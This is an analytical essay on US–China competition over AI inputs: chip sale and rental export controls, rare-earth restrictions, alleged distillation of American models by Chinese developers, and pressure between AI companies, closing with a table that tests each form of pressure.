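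### From chip sales to chip rental

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that errors in the first limits let Nvidia keep selling China slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800. BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia then sold China the slower H20.

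In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry. But the plan had leaked in July, and Heim estimates that Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile enough memory for several years. Export controls can therefore increase a rival's reserves at first if the rival learns of them in advance.

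BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) then set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the parameters of some closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by having officials judge certain sales to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. A condition in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China at half the American volume. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government still told its companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry.

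Throughout these years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed that position. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

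"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts as 16,000 units at its 8-bit speed, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in about five months, but would need more than 50 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The rule therefore allows small projects but blocks frontier training. BIS adds together data centres that work as one, but a developer might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators.

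The timing had little to do with any change in either country's lead. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, which officials suspect of diverting chips to China. It also describes a dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the BIS rule.

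### Delayed models in November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese developers were in difficulty (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). It said Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, which could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until mid-2027.

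This is weaker evidence of the rental rule's effect than the headlines implied. The sources are anonymous, and Z.ai was already late when the rule began. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most of the rule's effect is therefore still a forecast. Both companies kept releasing smaller updates. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same week and claimed that a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times as large.

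Cancelled contracts are more direct evidence. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If a gigawatt of computing costs $10–13 billion a year, $150 million would be enough to rent about 13,000 to 17,000 H100e for a year, roughly 20 times the new threshold. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and the region now has spare computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

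A longer release interval would lengthen the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If every Moonshot flagship arrived 4.4 months behind, as Kimi K3 did, and no other Chinese model did better in between, the lag would average 4.4 months plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would raise the average from 7.4 months to 10.4. Less computing power might also make each model worse, which would add to the lag.

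### Who controls the input

Moonshot is more exposed than Z.ai because it depends more on rented American chips, and no count of China's chips would show that. A rough estimate of a supplier's leverage is

capacity lost = share the supplier provides × part of that share the target can't replace in time.

To predict the effect of rental controls, an assessor needs to know what share of its computing power each company rents abroad and how much of that it could replace. Suppose two developers each use 100,000 H100e. One rents 80% of them abroad and could replace a quarter of those within a year, so it would lose 60% of its computing power in a cut-off. The other rents 20% and could replace half, so it would lose only 10%. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train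 on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

The most powerful supplier may own hardly any chips. ASML's machines give the Dutch government leverage over every advanced chip factory, regardless of how much computing power the Netherlands has. Foreign memory is a similar source of leverage. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

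China has this kind of leverage through rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It refines about 70% of the world's supply according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), and over 90% according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, including two needed for the strongest magnets. In October it added five more and extended the controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls foreign products that contain its chip technology.

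A bargain followed within weeks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year and the United States held back an additional 100% tariff, Exame reports. From 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, Washington also suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to the Federal Register (2025). The dates suggest that the suspension was part of the deal. No one would have expected these concessions from China's 5–15% share of the world's AI computing power.

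But knowing that a government controls supplies isn't enough to predict when it will use that control. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports, while the licences from April 2025 stayed in force. A week later the United States announced the rental rule. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Yet China then extended until 27 January 2027 another pause, on restrictions affecting gallium, germanium and other minerals bound for the United States, according to Open Magazine's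 *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Beijing may have been saving its threat for the trade talks, or it may have expected to lose more than it gained by restricting exports.

Coercion also encourages the target to stop depending on its suppliers. In 2025, Chinese officials urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but the company couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers in its offices. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for running the model. A developer with no Nvidia chips to go back to would have to stay with Huawei and solve the problems. Its orders would help pay for better Huawei chips, and its engineers would improve the software for the next customer.

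Chinese policy also accounts for some of this pressure. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Beijing had warned companies against Nvidia's H20 days before news of DeepSeek's failure. Ending American controls completely therefore might not restore Nvidia's market.

China will need time to replace American chips with its own. Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT is rated at 2 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, Tom's Hardware reports, against 5 × 10^16 for Nvidia's Rubin, and its memory is about a fifth as fast. Triolo calls 2027 a "critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks switching to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. China's own leverage over rare earths could weaken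 in the same way, since every threat to cut off supply makes a refinery elsewhere a better investment. A supplier that expects its customers to become independent anyway has a reason to use its leverage early.

### Copying a fielded model

A rival can learn from a model without taking it away from its owner, whereas a chip is useful to only one user at a time. In distillation, the rival sends a stronger model many questions, discards the answers that fail its checks, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. This helps most on problems the rival's model never solves by itself, because it can imitate a worked solution but would learn nothing from its own failed attempts.

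A model's reasoning is often more useful for distillation than its final answer, so American developers now hide or obscure much of it. Even so, distillation can be far cheaper than research. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between Alibaba and Claude models in three months. If each produced 2,000 tokens at $10 per million (both figures are assumptions), Alibaba would have obtained about 300 billion tokens for about $3 million. It would still need chips and a good base model of its own to use them.

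On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers and a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that hides where requests come from. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it breaches American developers' terms of use.

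The advisory names models and methods but gives little evidence that an outsider can check, and some of its dates don't fit the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It also says DeepSeek used the material in R1 and V3, but most of the listed models came out too late for the original R1, which DeepSeek had released by January 2025. They could have helped with later versions.

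The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, which came out only 37 days after Fable 5. That is enough time to improve a model late in post-training, but not to build one. The other models that Moonshot allegedly copied all date from 2025 or earlier, and Kimi K3 scores higher on Epoch's index than any American model released by the end of 2025. If the agencies' list of copied models is nearly complete, copying the older ones can't by itself explain Kimi K3's performance, so either the data from Fable 5 or Moonshot's own work must have made a large difference.

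Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. According to The Korea Times, Beijing rejected the agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations" and replied that many AI companies use distillation. That is true but doesn't answer the charge of disguised access. Some independent reporting supports the agencies. One Reuters source said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements also pointed to widespread distillation, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Several of the companies probably did distil American models, but it is much less certain that their progress depended mainly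 on it.

MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* quotes CISA's acting director as warning that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap". The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is equivalent to having four times as many chips, which is worth about six months by the earlier lag formula. A twofold effect would be worth three months. But a follower that relied on distillation alone would always have to wait for the leader's next release.

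The tighter safeguards of autumn 2026 might have been a good test, but the rental rule followed almost immediately, so either could cause a longer Chinese lag in 2027. VOA quotes Chan's view that limits on distillation should first slow post-training and intermediate releases, while limits on rental should mainly delay the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Comparing companies would also help, because if developers that train on domestic chips fell behind as fast as Moonshot, the safeguards would be the more likely cause.

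Denial also affects the two assets differently. If a government stops the next shipment of chips or ends a rental contract, the target immediately has less computing power than it planned. Blocking distillation only prevents further learning, because the follower keeps the model it has already trained. Limits on chips also don't stop anyone from collecting a model's answers, so companies have to provide most of the defence against distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that Washington may have to treat the outputs of frontier AI "as a form of technology transfer".

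### Pressure between companies

Companies can also deny each other access to their products, but there is usually an ordinary commercial explanation as well. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Such a cut-off disrupts the customer's business but gives little lasting leverage when another developer sells a model that is only weeks behind.

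Withdrawing computing power would hurt a competitor much more, since OpenAI and Anthropic depend on rented chips. Yet SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. At least for now, it evidently values the income more than anything it might gain by slowing them down.

Hiring a competitor's staff transfers knowledge of what worked and, perhaps more usefully, of what failed. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI for its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta had plenty of chips but weaker models, so a company with large reserves and disappointing results may be the most likely to recruit this way. However, Meta could have wanted the researchers only for the work they would do there, not for what they knew about OpenAI's, and their departure would have hurt OpenAI whatever the motive.

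Buying scarce chips or power is just as ambiguous. If Nvidia can make only a million chips in a quarter and one developer orders an extra 100,000, that developer's competitors get 100,000 fewer, even if it never thought about them. The best sign that a company meant to deprive its competitors would be that it kept paying for chips or power it didn't use. CoreWeave buys chips shortly before it needs them, which shows no such intention. Internal documents could settle the question, but without them an assessor should record the effect on competitors and leave the motive open.

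Suppliers that are not rivals can also restrict access. In early November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia had also lobbied against the rental rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It may have hoped that its own milder limit would make the rule unnecessary, but nobody has shown that.

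### A test for each form of pressure

An assessor can test whether a measure explains a form of pressure by identifying the asset under pressure, choosing the measure that would have predicted that pressure, and then looking for a case that doesn't fit.

| Form of pressure | Asset it targets | Measure that would have predicted it | Case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip sales | New chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Share of the target's supply that the other side controls and the target can't replace | The United States loosened its controls in January 2026, when China still lacked good substitutes |
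| Controls on chip rental | American chips that Chinese companies use abroad | Computing power by user, for each company | Washington left rental open for years after it restricted sales |
| Rare-earth restrictions | Refined metals and products that contain them | China's share of refining | China extended its pauses in November 2026 despite the rental rule |
| Distillation | Models on general release | Lag between released models, and ease of access | Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use |
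| Cutting off a competitor | Access to a model or rented chips | The competitor's dependence on that one supplier | SpaceX rents chips to its competitors |
| Hiring a competitor's staff | Unpublished knowledge of methods | Large reserves combined with weaker models | A company may simply need more researchers |
| Buying up chips or power | Supply for the next year or two | Scarcity, and purchases beyond the buyer's needs | CoreWeave buys shortly before use |

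A lead in deployed capability predicts distillation fairly well, because a follower gains only from distilling a model better than its own. The Moonshot case qualifies this, since a slightly weaker model can be a better target if it is easier to reach. For export controls, total chip holdings predict who *could* gain from denying supplies, but dependence on a particular supplier predicts much better who can deny them and how much it will hurt.

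The assessor should also check whether a measure changed before the policy did, since a measure that stays the same can't explain a change in policy. American control over the supply of advanced chips was strong in January 2026, when Washington relaxed its rules on their sale, and still strong in November, when it restricted their rental. The Megaspeed scandal and the state of the trade talks explain that reversal better than any estimate of the American lead.
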